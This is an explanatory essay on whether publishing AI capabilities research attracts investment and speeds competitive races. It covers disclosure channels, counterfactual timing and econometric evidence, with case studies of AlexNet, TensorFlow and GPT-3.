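# Does publishing AI capabilities research attract investment and speed up races?

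## What it means to say that publishing attracts investment

AI laboratories make their work known by publishing research papers, reporting scores on standard tests, releasing code and trained models, and selling products. The debate over publishing AI capabilities research is about how investors and rival laboratories respond. They may put more money into AI once they learn what a system can do, get more out of the money they already spend, or hurry because somebody else seems to be ahead. If they do, publishing may leave everyone less time to make advanced systems safe, but if they don't, a laboratory that keeps quiet gives up the benefits of open science and gets little in return.

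AI researchers have historically held strong norms in favour of openness, partly because open work lets them build on one another's results, according to *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019). By 2019 the field had divided, and in February OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing malicious uses. A separate worry is speed. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company generally does not publish its capabilities research because it does not want to advance the rate of progress. OpenAI had a similar concern before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, and asked forecasters with good track records how changes to the release would affect racing, safety standards and the pace of AI. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), they predicted that a further six-month delay, and quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received,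 would reduce acceleration. OpenAI called the forecasting method experimental and added that quiet publicity achieves less when anyone can try the new capability.

Others doubt that withholding research helps much. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, once thought that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* he says he now expects them to race about as hard as they can regardless. The safety researcher Paul Christiano, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, grants that such information may increase "the amount or quality of investment" but favours sharing it because he thinks better understanding reduces risk more than the added investment raises it. Openness also lets outsiders see some of what laboratories are doing, which Shevlane and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense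 Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), consider necessary for holding laboratories accountable.

Part of the disagreement comes from merging three claims: that disclosure spreads knowledge, that it raises investment, and that it makes rivals race. A method can spread to a hundred universities without changing any company's budget. A company can double its budget because it gained customers, without considering its competitors. Companies can also race while hiding their methods from each other. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon left in September 2026 rather than contribute to what he sees as a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. But one of the two companies had said three years earlier that it mostly kept its capabilities research to itself, so even if he is right about the race, its existence is little evidence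 that publication caused it.

### Results, disclosures and investment

A capability result is a finding about what an AI system can do, or about a method that makes it do more. "This model solves 60 percent of a set of programming problems" is a capability result, and so is "this change to training halves the computing power we need". Disclosure means making the result known outside the organisation that produced it. Take a laboratory with a model that turns a written description into working software. It could disclose the result as:

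- a paper that explains the model's design and training;
- a test score, such as the 60 percent, with no further detail;
- the code that trained the model;
- the weights, meaning the learned numbers that make up the model, which others can then run and modify (hence "open weights");
- a product, such as a website where customers type a description and receive a program.

The score and the product are demonstrations, which show that something can be done but not how. A detailed paper is a method disclosure because it explains how to build the system, and training code usually is too. A paper that omits the training details is closer to a demonstration, since it reveals little more than a test score would. Weights don't fit well in either category, because they give others a working system but don't by themselves explain how to train a better one. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*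 (2018), a report on AI misuse, outlines how reproducing a capability takes less skill as a laboratory becomes more open about it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, also treats openness as a matter of degree along several dimensions, and considers code, science, data and capabilities separately because their consequences differ.

Investment can similarly be divided into amount and quality. The amount is the money, computing power and staff devoted to AI. If a firm reads about the programming model and raises its AI budget from 100 to 200 million dollars, the amount has gone up. The quality is how much progress those inputs produce per unit. If the firm keeps its budget at 100 million but adopts the training change that halves its need for computing power, the quality has gone up, though this would not appear in its accounts. Christiano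 describes how each could increase. People who had underestimated the models may invest more once they learn better, and good evaluations may point researchers towards more effective work.

A race is a contest in which each developer moves faster or takes less care because of how far along its rivals are, so high spending alone does not make a race.

### Five channels from disclosure to spending

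Disclosure can affect other people's investment through at least five channels, and they do not all push the same way.

1. A result shows that something is possible. Suppose a project costs 100 million dollars and returns 300 million if it works, and nothing if it fails. A firm that gives it a 20 percent chance expects 60 million back and stays out. After somebody else's demonstration the firm puts the chance at 90 percent, expects 270 million, and goes ahead, although nobody has told it how.
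2. A result says how. The reader of a method can skip the experiments that failed for the original laboratory. That improves the quality of investment directly. The effect on the amount is less obvious, because a firm could treat the saving as a reason to spend less.
3. A disclosure hands over tools. Code and open weights let people start who could not have built the foundations themselves. They also give some firms a reason to cancel their own models and use the free one.
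4. A result shows that a rival is ahead. A firm that never doubted the project was possible may still bring forward its launch, or cut short its safety testing, on learning that a competitor has got there.
5. Disclosure lowers the private return on research. If competitors can copy a discovery, the firm that paid for it earns less from it, and has less reason to pay for the next one. This pushes investment down.

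How much the first channel matters depends on what the audience already believed. Christiano argues that people who work with language models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so published information about capabilities mostly informs outsiders, and the people pushing progress fastest respond to it least. This seems right for demonstrations, but it applies poorly to methods, because expert rivals are the readers best equipped to use them.

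Publishing can also reduce investment, which arguments about attracting investment tend to leave out. Bostrom traces this old idea in economics to Joseph Schumpeter: the prospect of a temporary monopoly gives firms a reason to innovate, so a rule that made secrets or patents harder to keep could spread existing techniques but slow the development of new ones. Firms would still have some reasons to innovate under such a rule. They do original research partly to stay skilled enough to use other people's. Copying takes time, so the originator keeps a head start. A firm may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. For example, a mining company that invents a technique for opening up its own ore deposits can profit even if other miners copy it. Openness also helps with hiring, because strong young researchers prefer employers who let them publish.

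Bostrom distinguishes a general rule of openness from one laboratory's decision to publish. A general rule reduces what every firm can expect to earn from its discoveries. When only one laboratory publishes, it mostly gives away its own advantage, while the others gain knowledge and keep their incentive to do research. He finds the effect of a rule on progress ambiguous, but thinks a single laboratory's openness plausibly speeds progress, at least in theoretical work and process improvements. He notes an exception in a growth model by Saint-Paul, where, for some parameter values, a philanthropist's free innovations displace so much commercial research that growth falls.

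His argument about racing is that the gaps between developers narrow if they all have the same algorithms or code, whether or not anyone feels left behind. A leader that needs six months to build and test a safety mechanism can then no longer take that time without losing its lead. So disclosing a method could make a race more dangerous even if no one's budget changes. The direction of this effect is also open to dispute, since *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of rival firms, implies that revealing internal progress can help them sustain a slower pace.

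### The counterfactual

Saying that a publication sped things up means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the result had stayed private. Nobody can observe that counterfactual.

Suppose a rival would find a key result on its own after 6 months, then need 10 more months to build a system with it. It would finish in month 16. If a laboratory publishes the result at month 0, the rival finishes in month 10. But if the result would have leaked at month 2 anyway, for example through a departing employee, the rival would have finished in month 12 without the publication.

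| What happens | Rival has the key result | Rival's system is ready | What publishing at month 0 gains the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory publishes | Month 0 | Month 10 | |
| No publication and no leak | Month 6 | Month 16 | 6 months |
| No publication, leak at month 2 | Month 2 | Month 12 | 2 months |

In general, publication in month 0 gains the rival min(*d*, *l*) months, where *d* is the month in which it would have made the discovery itself and *l* is the month in which it would have heard of it some other way. The 10 months of building don't affect the gain, because the rival needs them with or without publication. The gain can shrink if the rival is short of something other than knowledge. If its chips arrive only in month 4, it can't start building until then, even with the published result. Its system is ready in month 14, compared with month 16 without publication, so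 the gain is 2 months instead of 6.

Building costs the rival 100 million dollars a month in this example. By the end of month 6, the rival has spent 600 million dollars on building if the research is published and chips are not short, and nothing if it is neither published nor leaked. That difference could be extra investment or the same investment made earlier, because the system costs one billion dollars either way. If the rival finishes in month 10 and stops, the totals are equal again by month 16, and publication only moved the spending forward. If the rival goes straight on to another system at the same rate, it has spent 1.6 billion dollars by month 16 instead of 1 billion, and the 600 million counts as extra for as long as its later spending does not fall.

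Whether later spending or progress does fall is disputed. Christiano expects a later slowdown to offset part of any acceleration, because investors who scale up early use up the easy improvements and find further scaling harder. For software agents built on language models, he guesses that speeding AI up by a day now slows it by half a day later, and he is sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9 days. He also mentions the opposite view, that momentum makes early acceleration compound. He gives no measurements to support either his estimates or the opposite view.

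The value of *d* depends on multiple discovery, which is when two groups reach the same result independently. If several groups are close to a result, the others gain little when one of them publishes it first. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user has a language model write out intermediate steps before its answer, looks like such a case. According to Christiano, people came up with it several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained GPT-3. But he adds that it didn't spread widely at the time because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique did not yet work very well. The counterfactual therefore depends on when a rival would have found the result, believed in it and put money behind it, which may be much later than the first independent discovery.

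As for *l*, laboratories seldom keep results private forever. Kokotajlo guesses that a frontier capability typically exists for 3 to 9 months before the public hears of it. If that is roughly right, a laboratory is often choosing between disclosing a result now and disclosing it later the same year, and disclosing it now gives a rival at most the months in between.

### Two ways of measuring an effect

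Researchers can't observe the counterfactual, so they estimate it. A common method, the event study, measures how share prices move around the date of an announcement. The researcher works out how a company's shares usually move with the rest of the market. Suppose they normally rise one percent when the market rises one percent. If the market rises one percent on the day of an announcement and the shares rise four percent, the researcher attributes the other three percentage points to the announcement. For a company worth 100 billion dollars, that is about 3 billion dollars of value.

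*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines 29 releases of leading models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. For each release, it ranks American firms by their exposure to AI, estimated from the previous 13 weeks of share prices, and compares the most exposed firms with the least. Shares in the most exposed firms did better in the days around the releases. This is decent evidence that investors learn something from a release, but it doesn't show which part of the release they learn from, because the 29 releases include both models with open weights and products whose makers kept the weights private.

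Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. Suppose firms well placed to use a newly published method raise their yearly AI spending from 30 to 50 million dollars, while similar firms that cannot use it go from 30 to 38 million. The first group's spending rose by 20 million, but 8 million of that would probably have come anyway, so the estimated effect is 12 million. This estimate assumes that spending in the two groups would have risen by the same amount without the publication.

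Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, give a recent example of the reasoning, although their outcome is hiring. They took the September 2025 release of Claude Code 2.0, Anthropic's programming agent, and fixed each firm's exposure to AI agents just before it, using the way its share price had moved with weekly use of such agents. They state their assumption openly: without the release, more and less exposed firms would have seen similar growth in job advertisements, after allowing for industry and firm characteristics. Before the release they find no significant relation between exposure and that growth, which is what the assumption requires. Over the six months after it, firms one standard deviation more exposed had 4.73 percent lower growth. (They call this an event study. The term covers both designs in practice.)

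### Recurring weaknesses in the evidence

Four problems come up again and again when people use cases like these to show that publishing attracts investment.

When people discuss whether publishing attracts investment, they usually cite papers they remember because a funding boom followed. Thousands of other papers reported better results without changing anyone's budget, and a fair estimate of the effect of publishing would have to count them.

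The effect of publishing on investment is often hard to isolate because other possible causes occur at the same time. A laboratory may publish a paper, launch a product and announce a funding round in the same week, while a competitor does something similar. Even daily share prices do not always separate these effects. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) proposes to study capability disclosures as shocks to investors' beliefs. Two of its candidate events fall on 23 and 24 February, and it suggests that a fuller study might treat them as one cluster.

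Laboratories tend to publish breakthroughs soon after making them, so it is hard to tell what caused the spending that follows. It could be a response to the publication, or it could come from the laboratory and its backers, who would have known about the breakthrough anyway. To separate the two effects, researchers need a result that stayed private for a while, or a change in publication rules that didn't affect the science.

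Lastly, market value is often used as a proxy for investment. A rise in a company's share price means that investors expect more profit from it, but the company may not spend any more as a result. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) studies "AI washing" among listed Chinese firms, where companies promote their AI without investing to match. The firms that did this most had unusually high returns for three to six months after their disclosures. Share prices can still be linked to later spending. Borri and colleagues use them to measure firms' exposure to AI, and find that firms one standard deviation more exposed to AI in general went on to have about 9 percent higher growth in capital expenditure. They find no such relation for exposure to AI agents in particular once they control for general exposure, so a share-price reaction to one kind of AI news may not help predict what firms will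 spend.

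## AlexNet and TensorFlow: deep learning made public, 2012–2015

In deep learning, a program learns from examples by adjusting the connections in a neural network, a many-layered structure loosely modeled on the brain. The idea is decades old, but until 2012 few researchers expected it to work on large problems. A contest result that autumn changed researchers' minds, and within weeks companies were offering money to hire the people behind it.

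The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge was an annual competition that began in 2010. Entrants trained programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, then had them identify the main object in new ones, choosing from 1,000 categories. A program got five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

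*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) described the network now called AlexNet. Training one network took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. The winning score came from averaging seven networks, and one alone had an error rate of about 18 percent. Each network was too big for a single card's three gigabytes of memory, so each card held half, and the halves exchanged data only at certain layers. Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote that memory and training time were the main limits on the network's size, and that their experiments suggested faster cards and bigger datasets would be enough to improve the results. A company that read the paper learned how to build the system and that spending more on the same approach would probably produce better results.

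The contest score came out in October with an outline of the method. The full paper followed in December, with public code for running such networks on graphics cards. Buyers started making offers before the paper came out. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) quotes Krizhevsky's recollection that acquisition offers started arriving in the weeks after the results, so a demonstration and a rough description were apparently enough to attract them.

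The method spread quickly. Most entrants in the 2013 contest used networks of the same type, and the winning error rate fell to about 11.7 percent that year and 6.7 percent the next. So this disclosure almost certainly spread knowledge, but its effect on investment is harder to establish.

### The sale of a three-person company

According to the journalist Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), the Chinese search company Baidu made an early offer of about 12 million dollars for Hinton and his two students to join it for a few years. Hinton suspected that others would pay more. The three set up a company, DNNresearch, which had no product and no plans for one, and in December 2012 Hinton auctioned it by email from a hotel at Lake Tahoe during a conference they were attending. The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, a two-year-old London start-up that had little cash and offered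 its own shares. DeepMind dropped out early and Microsoft later. Hinton stopped the bidding at 44 million dollars and sold to Google, where he preferred to work. Baidu might have bid more, so the price, nearly 15 million dollars per person, is a lower bound on what the three were worth to the bidders.

Google could have read the paper and downloaded the code for free. It had reason to pay the Toronto group anyway, partly because the paper did not contain everything the group knew. Ahmed and Wahed point out that researchers still had a limited understanding of why deep learning works, so much of the skill came from years of practice. Publishing the method made that skill more valuable, because many companies now wanted to use the method and few people knew how. Like Bostrom's mining company, the Toronto group could profit from a technique that anyone could copy, because it had the expertise.

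It is less clear that AlexNet brought new investors into the field. Google had started a deep learning project in 2011, and in June 2012 its researchers reported training a network on 16,000 processor cores. Microsoft had worked on speech recognition with Hinton's students, and DeepMind had existed since 2010. Even Baidu's approach came through Kai Yu, who had been on the winning team in the first ImageNet contest. These people already followed the field closely, and by Christiano's argument a demonstration should move such people least. AlexNet moved them a great deal, presumably because experts had disagreed about whether deep learning could handle large problems. The result was also relevant to how well Google was investing, since AlexNet had done so well with two gaming cards while Google's own project was using a thousand machines.

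Without the Toronto group, another team would probably have produced a similar result before long. In 2009, Raina, Madhavan and Ng had already proposed graphics cards as the solution to deep learning being too slow for large applications. Ahmed and Wahed, who call the success of graphics cards unanticipated, cite that paper for the view that deep learning was too slow. In 2011, Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland won a traffic-sign contest with networks trained on graphics cards. A delay of a year or two seems a reasonable guess, though nobody can check it.

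Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for an undisclosed price. Press reports at the time put it at between $400 million and somewhat over $500 million, and Metz later put it at $650 million. This purchase had a looser connection to AlexNet. DeepMind's best-known work, published only a month earlier, was a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. The program's network belonged to the same family as AlexNet, and Metz writes that Hinton, by then at Google, travelled to London to help assess the company.

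### Whether the purchases drew the money

Venture capitalists who put money into AI start-ups after 2012 may have been responding to these purchases more than to any paper. The purchases were evidence that large companies would pay for start-ups that used a technique, whereas a paper was evidence only that the technique worked. Many venture investments make their return through such sales.

Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2025), in *The Signaling Value of Technology Venture Acquisitions*, measured this effect across American technology. They matched 2,023 ventures that other companies bought between 2014 and 2016 with ventures of similar age and funding that stayed independent. For each company, they used the text of business descriptions to identify a small neighbourhood of the most similar start-ups. They excluded independent companies that fell inside a purchased company's neighbourhood, since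 the purchase might have affected them too. Average venture investment tripled in the neighbourhoods of purchased companies relative to the others, and the probability that a new start-up there raised venture money rose by almost 7 percent.

The effect was larger in neighbourhoods with few funded start-ups, and in those where purchases or venture investment had already been high. Deep learning around 2013 plausibly met both conditions, since it had few start-ups and some very rich companies were interested in them. Jin and colleagues also found that purchases by Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft had about the same effect as other purchases. Some economists expect purchases by dominant companies to reduce investment instead. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work by Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, who found that venture investment in similar start-ups fell after major purchases by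 Facebook and Google, as if investors were avoiding a "kill zone" around a dominant company.

Neither AI purchase is in this sample, since DNNresearch sold in 2012 and DeepMind was British. The result also may not carry over to AI, because a buyer chooses a field that looks promising, and a venture capitalist may find it promising for the same reason. If both read the AlexNet paper, purchases and venture money will rise together even if neither influences the other. Matching companies on age and past funding does not remove this problem, because the news about the field arrives later.

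The two AI purchases also differed in how soon the public learned the price. The University of Toronto announced the sale of DNNresearch in March 2013 without giving the price, so few investors could have reacted to the $44 million. Investors could read about DeepMind's price within days of its sale. If either purchase set off venture funding for AI, it was more likely DeepMind's.

Google's purchases of DNNresearch and DeepMind can explain investment separately from publication only if they would have happened without it. The ImageNet contest led companies to make offers, and those offers led to the creation of DNNresearch, so any venture money that its sale attracted was an indirect effect of disclosure. But Google might well have bought DeepMind even if DeepMind had published nothing, since a company can show its work to a buyer in private, and other investors would still have learned the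 price. A laboratory that keeps its results secret can therefore still draw money into its field by selling itself for a large sum.

### What AlexNet did to the value of patents

AlexNet could also have affected companies with no interest in buying a laboratory. A carmaker's patented system for spotting pedestrians, for example, becomes more useful once image recognition improves. In *The Value of AI Innovations in non-IT Firms*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested whether investors agreed.

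They used about 1.6 million US patents granted to listed companies outside the IT sector between 2001 and 2023. They valued each patent using an existing estimate of how much its owner's market value rose around the grant date, adjusted for unrelated share price movements. They then grouped the companies by how well suited their employees' tasks were to AI and compared the groups before and after September 2012, using a difference-in-differences method. After AlexNet, the value of AI patents rose 32.3 percent in highly exposed companies relative to less exposed ones. Comparing patents in the same technology class and month raised the estimate to 37.5 percent. Under the first estimate, if AI patents in both groups were worth 10 million dollars before AlexNet and those in the less exposed group kept that value, those in the highly exposed group would be worth about 13.2 million afterwards.

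Before 2012 the two groups do not differ significantly, as the method requires. But the 32 percent is an average over the whole "after" period, which runs to 2023 and so includes later AI developments such as the arrival of ChatGPT. The measure of exposure is also weak because it comes from a 2020 survey. A company that invested heavily in AI after 2012 may have ended up with a workforce that looked suited to AI in 2020, so the grouping could partly be a result of the investment it is meant to explain.

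The results by type of technology also fit poorly with the AlexNet explanation. Chen and colleagues split AI patents into eight kinds and compared each with ordinary patents. Computer vision, the field of AlexNet's breakthrough, was the only kind whose patents were worth no more than ordinary ones. This comparison covers the whole period and does not isolate the change after 2012, so it does not refute the main result. Still, if cheaper and better image recognition had driven the increase, vision patents would be the first place to look for it.

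Even if the 32 percent is right, it measures market value, not spending. Patent counts are a somewhat better guide to effort. AI's share of the patents in the sample rose from 7 percent in 2001 to 23 percent in 2023, but a shrinking share of firms produced them, with more patents each. That looks more like growing effort by companies that already had the expertise than like newcomers responding to a free method.

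### Hiring as a form of investment

Employing researchers is part of investment in AI, and published papers show whom researchers work for. Ahmed and Wahed used these records to see which organisations entered the field after 2012. They collected 171,394 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at 57 leading computer science conferences, ten of them about AI. For each AI conference, they combined other conferences into a synthetic control that followed the same path before 2012. They used the control's later path to estimate what would have happened without the rise of deep learning. The table gives the average difference from that estimate in the years after the contest.

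| Authors' organisation | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| 46 technology firms in the Fortune Global 500 | 44 more |
| Other firms in the Fortune Global 500 | No clear change |
| Firms outside the Fortune Global 500 | 16 more |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 40 more |
| Universities ranked 51–200 | No clear change |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 14 fewer |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 6 fewer |

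The increase for the large technology firms is substantial, given that they averaged 23 papers per conference a year over the whole dataset. Most of the growth in company research came from work with universities, usually elite ones, which had the trained scientists while the firms had the computing power. The same group of firms shows no such increase at software engineering conferences, so companies were not simply publishing more of everything. Ahmed and Wahed also find no effect when they move the contest's date to 2009, so the change did not start years earlier.

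The timing after 2012 is harder to reconcile with a response to one paper. The gap is small until 2014, grows mainly from 2016, and reaches about 180 papers per conference in 2019. By then Google had released TensorFlow and its own AI chips, and DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players. The study attributes the whole gap to the 2012 contest, so it is better evidence about the rise of deep learning than about the disclosure of AlexNet. The estimate may also be too high, because a firm that moved a researcher from computer networking to deep learning would add papers to the AI conferences and remove them from the comparison group.

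Knowledge of deep learning spread widely, but research became concentrated in organisations that could pay for the computing power. Everyone could read the AlexNet paper, and almost any university could afford the two gaming cards used to train the model. According to the OpenAI analysis that Ahmed and Wahed use, the computing power behind leading AI systems then began doubling every 3.4 months instead of about every two years. Lower-ranked universities could not keep up with that growth.

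Companies also used papers to decide whom to hire. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) tracks the careers of about 150,000 computer science researchers. Three years after finishing their doctorates, 5 percent of the 2005 graduates worked at Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM, compared with 11 percent of the 2020 graduates. The share in academia fell from 61 to 47 percent. Each additional AI conference paper before graduation was associated with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of starting at one of the six firms, an increase of about 7 percent over the average. Papers in other areas of computer science were more closely linked to academic jobs.

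This could just mean that people who want to work at Google write AI papers. To get closer to cause and effect, Miserocchi and colleagues used public reviews from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Among about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020, they compared accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar careers and reviewer scores. Luck plays a large part in such decisions. When another leading AI conference had some submissions judged twice, about 60 percent of the papers accepted the first time were rejected the second time. Among authors who were not already at one of the six firms, acceptance raised the chance of moving to one by 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers.

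But ICLR also puts rejected papers online, so a rival could learn the method whether or not the paper was accepted. Acceptance gave authors a mark of quality that helped employers pick them out. The study is therefore good evidence that publication venues direct hiring, but it provides very little evidence about what would happen if a laboratory kept its findings to itself.

When Google recruits a professor, its investment in AI goes up, but the number of AI researchers in the world stays the same. Total research effort rises only if the higher pay brings new people into the field or the researcher gets more done with Google's computers. Five years after moving to one of the six firms, researchers were publishing about 57 percent less than those who had taken tenure-track posts, and 46 percent less on AI. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate the loss at roughly 1,050 AI papers a year, but caution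 that some researchers may have published unusually heavily beforehand to get hired. If their estimate is even roughly right, publication attracts a kind of investment that later reduces publication.

### TensorFlow: opening what Google already had

The Toronto group disclosed AlexNet almost as soon as it had built the network. TensorFlow, Google's software for building and training neural networks, is a cleaner test of disclosure's effects because Google used it privately first. Google had been developing such software since 2011, beginning with an internal system called DistBelief. On 9 November 2015, it made TensorFlow free for anyone to use and modify. The release barely changed what Google itself could do, so if other companies' prospects changed, the release is the likely reason.

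The release also surprised people, who had expected Google to guard its AI software. Google had several possible motives. It sold cloud computing to people who train networks, and it wanted to hire engineers who already knew its tools. It may also have wanted to avoid a repeat of what happened with MapReduce, its system for processing data on many machines. Google described MapReduce in a 2004 paper without releasing the code, so outsiders wrote their own version, and engineers who knew one had to retrain to use the other.

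In *Engineering value*, Rock (2022) studied how the release affected the market value of other companies. He assumes that a programmer will learn deep learning if the skill raises her pay enough to make learning it worthwhile. Easier software makes the skill easier to learn, so more people learn it and companies can expect to pay less for it in future. A firm that has built a product around deep learning might expect to need 100 specialists at 200,000 dollars a year each. If investors come to think that 180,000 will be enough, the firm's expected costs fall by 2 million dollars a year and its shares should rise, while a firm with no use for deep learning gains nothing.

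This gives a natural comparison between companies with more and fewer AI skills. Rock counted the skills that employees of listed companies reported on LinkedIn, the professional networking site, in each quarter from 2014 to 2017. He left Google out. In simplified form, his difference-in-differences equation for the market value of firm *i* in quarter *t* is

*MV*ᵢₜ = *β*₃ *AI*ᵢₜ + *β*₄ (*Post*ₜ × *AI*ᵢₜ) + controls,

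where *AI* is the logarithm of the firm's count of AI skills and *Post* is 1 after the release and 0 before it. The controls include the firm's assets, its workers' education and other technical skills, along with fixed differences between firms and between quarters. The coefficient *β*₄ measures how much more an AI skill goes with market value after the release than before.

Rock estimates that TensorFlow's release added 7.2 to 11.2 million dollars to a company's value for each 1 percent more AI skills it had. If one company had 200 recorded AI skills and an otherwise similar one had 202, the release would have added roughly 7 to 11 million dollars more to the second company's value. The rise begins around the end of 2015, with no notable trend beforehand. There is no comparable jump for skills in linear regression, an older statistical method that many of the same companies use, or for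 skills in management or advertising.

The largest users of AI account for much of the result. Without the top fifth of firms by AI skills, the estimate falls to about $3 million per 1 percent and is only weakly significant. Rock also compared firms that had any deep learning skills at the time of the release with weighted combinations of firms that had none. The release was associated with a gain of about $14.3 billion per firm, but the first group had only 60 firms, and the standard error was $4.9 billion. In the main regressions, additional AI skills are associated with lower market value before the release, by almost as much as the release adds. He takes this to mean that most of the returns to AI skills came after 2015. The estimate therefore measures a recovery from a negative starting point.

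Rock concedes that his data cannot show that TensorFlow was the cause. The data are quarterly, and other things happened in AI during that quarter. OpenAI, for instance, announced its founding in December 2015 with pledges of one billion dollars. Rock argues that something made AI skills easier to acquire at that time, whether or not it was TensorFlow, and points to the jump in deep learning skills on LinkedIn and in Google searches for the subject. That is enough for his own question, which is about skills and company value, but it leaves the effect of the release uncertain. Free alternatives such as Theano, Caffe and Torch also existed already, so without TensorFlow people would have learned on software that was harder to use, or waited for a better package from another company.

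None of this amounts to a measurement of spending. In the economic model that Rock uses, a firm's market value is the sum of its assets, each multiplied by its price:

*V* = *λ*₁*K*₁ + *λ*₂*K*₂ + …

Here *K* is the quantity of an asset the firm has built up, such as machines or know-how, and *λ* is what each unit is worth to investors. Investment raises *K*. Rock argues that TensorFlow raised *λ*, making AI projects that companies had already paid for more valuable. He found no link between AI skills and productivity in these years, which is consistent with investors pricing in future benefits.

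A higher *λ* should encourage a firm to build more, as Rock's model predicts, but the firm's spending could still rise or fall. If the firm with 100 specialists at 200,000 dollars responds to the lower salary of 180,000 by hiring five more, its wage bill falls from 20 million to 18.9 million dollars. If it hires 20 more, the bill rises to 21.6 million. Rock's data cover companies' skills and market value but not their AI budgets, so they can't show which happened after November 2015.

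## GPT-3 and the scaling-law papers, 2020

The language models that followed GPT-3 offer better evidence on spending than TensorFlow's release does, because their developers usually disclosed enough about model size and chips to estimate what each model cost. OpenAI disclosed some details of GPT-3 and withheld others, so the case also gives some idea of which disclosures mattered.

### What OpenAI published and what it kept

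A language model predicts text one piece at a time. Researchers measure its error with a number called the loss, which is lower when the model gave a higher probability to the piece of text that actually came next. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, in which they reported that the loss falls predictably as the model, its training data and its computing power grow. For computing power the relation is

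*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05,

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power that goes into training and *C*₀ is a constant fitted to experiments. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so the loss falls by 11 percent. A thousand times the computing power cuts it by 29 percent. Similar formulas hold for the size of the model and the amount of data, provided the other inputs are not in short supply. In October, another OpenAI paper reported curves of the same kind for models of images, video and mathematics.

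Ten times the computing power reduced a model's loss by only 11 percent, but a laboratory could now predict that improvement. It could train a few small models cheaply, fit a curve to the results, and estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. The formula did not predict what a model with a lower loss would be able to do.

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper on 28 May 2020. The model had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and used a version of the Transformer, a type of neural network that Google had published in 2017. A user could type a few examples of a new task, and GPT-3 would often continue correctly without further training. Many people had expected such a large increase in size to bring diminishing returns. The essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* says that most observers, including its author, were surprised that the gains continued.

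The GPT-3 paper gave the model's design and its hyperparameters, the settings that control training. OpenAI did not release the weights or the training software. From June 2020, it let selected outsiders send text to GPT-3 and receive replies through a programming interface, while the model stayed on OpenAI's computers. Competitors therefore got most of the method and a convincing demonstration that it worked, but they had to write their own software and pay for their own training.

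### The models that followed

Ben Cottier, then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, traced how models like GPT-3 spread over the next two years. In *Background for Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022), he counts a model as GPT-3-like if it predicts text, uses its whole network for every prediction, and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. It must also have enough training data to roughly follow the scaling laws. He uses the threshold to approximate ability, but concedes that it is flawed because a developer can waste any amount of computing power.

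To find such models, Cottier filtered a public database of machine learning systems and checked a list of Chinese models. He also asked people in the field, including Connor Leahy, who co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that wanted to replicate GPT-3. He then studied nine models in detail. Two of them, PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B, did not meet his definition, but he included them because they looked like failed attempts. He was right to include them, because successes alone would have shown little about what stops people.

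By September 2022 he had found 13 GPT-3-like models, including GPT-3 itself. The table shows how he judged some of them, and the two failed attempts, against GPT-3.

| Model | Developer | Made public | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei and Chinese partners | April 2021 | Worse |
| HyperClova | Naver (South Korea) | May 2021 | Uncertain |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | Apparently better |
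| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | Better |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | Worse |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | Much better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | Slightly worse (later revised) |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | August 2022 | Probably better |

The order changes if the models are dated by when their training ended, which Cottier tried to establish. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, only seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but kept it private for a year, so it was published 19 months after GPT-3. OpenAI had also waited before publishing. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, about 14 months before Gopher. His search could find only public models, so he may have missed others.

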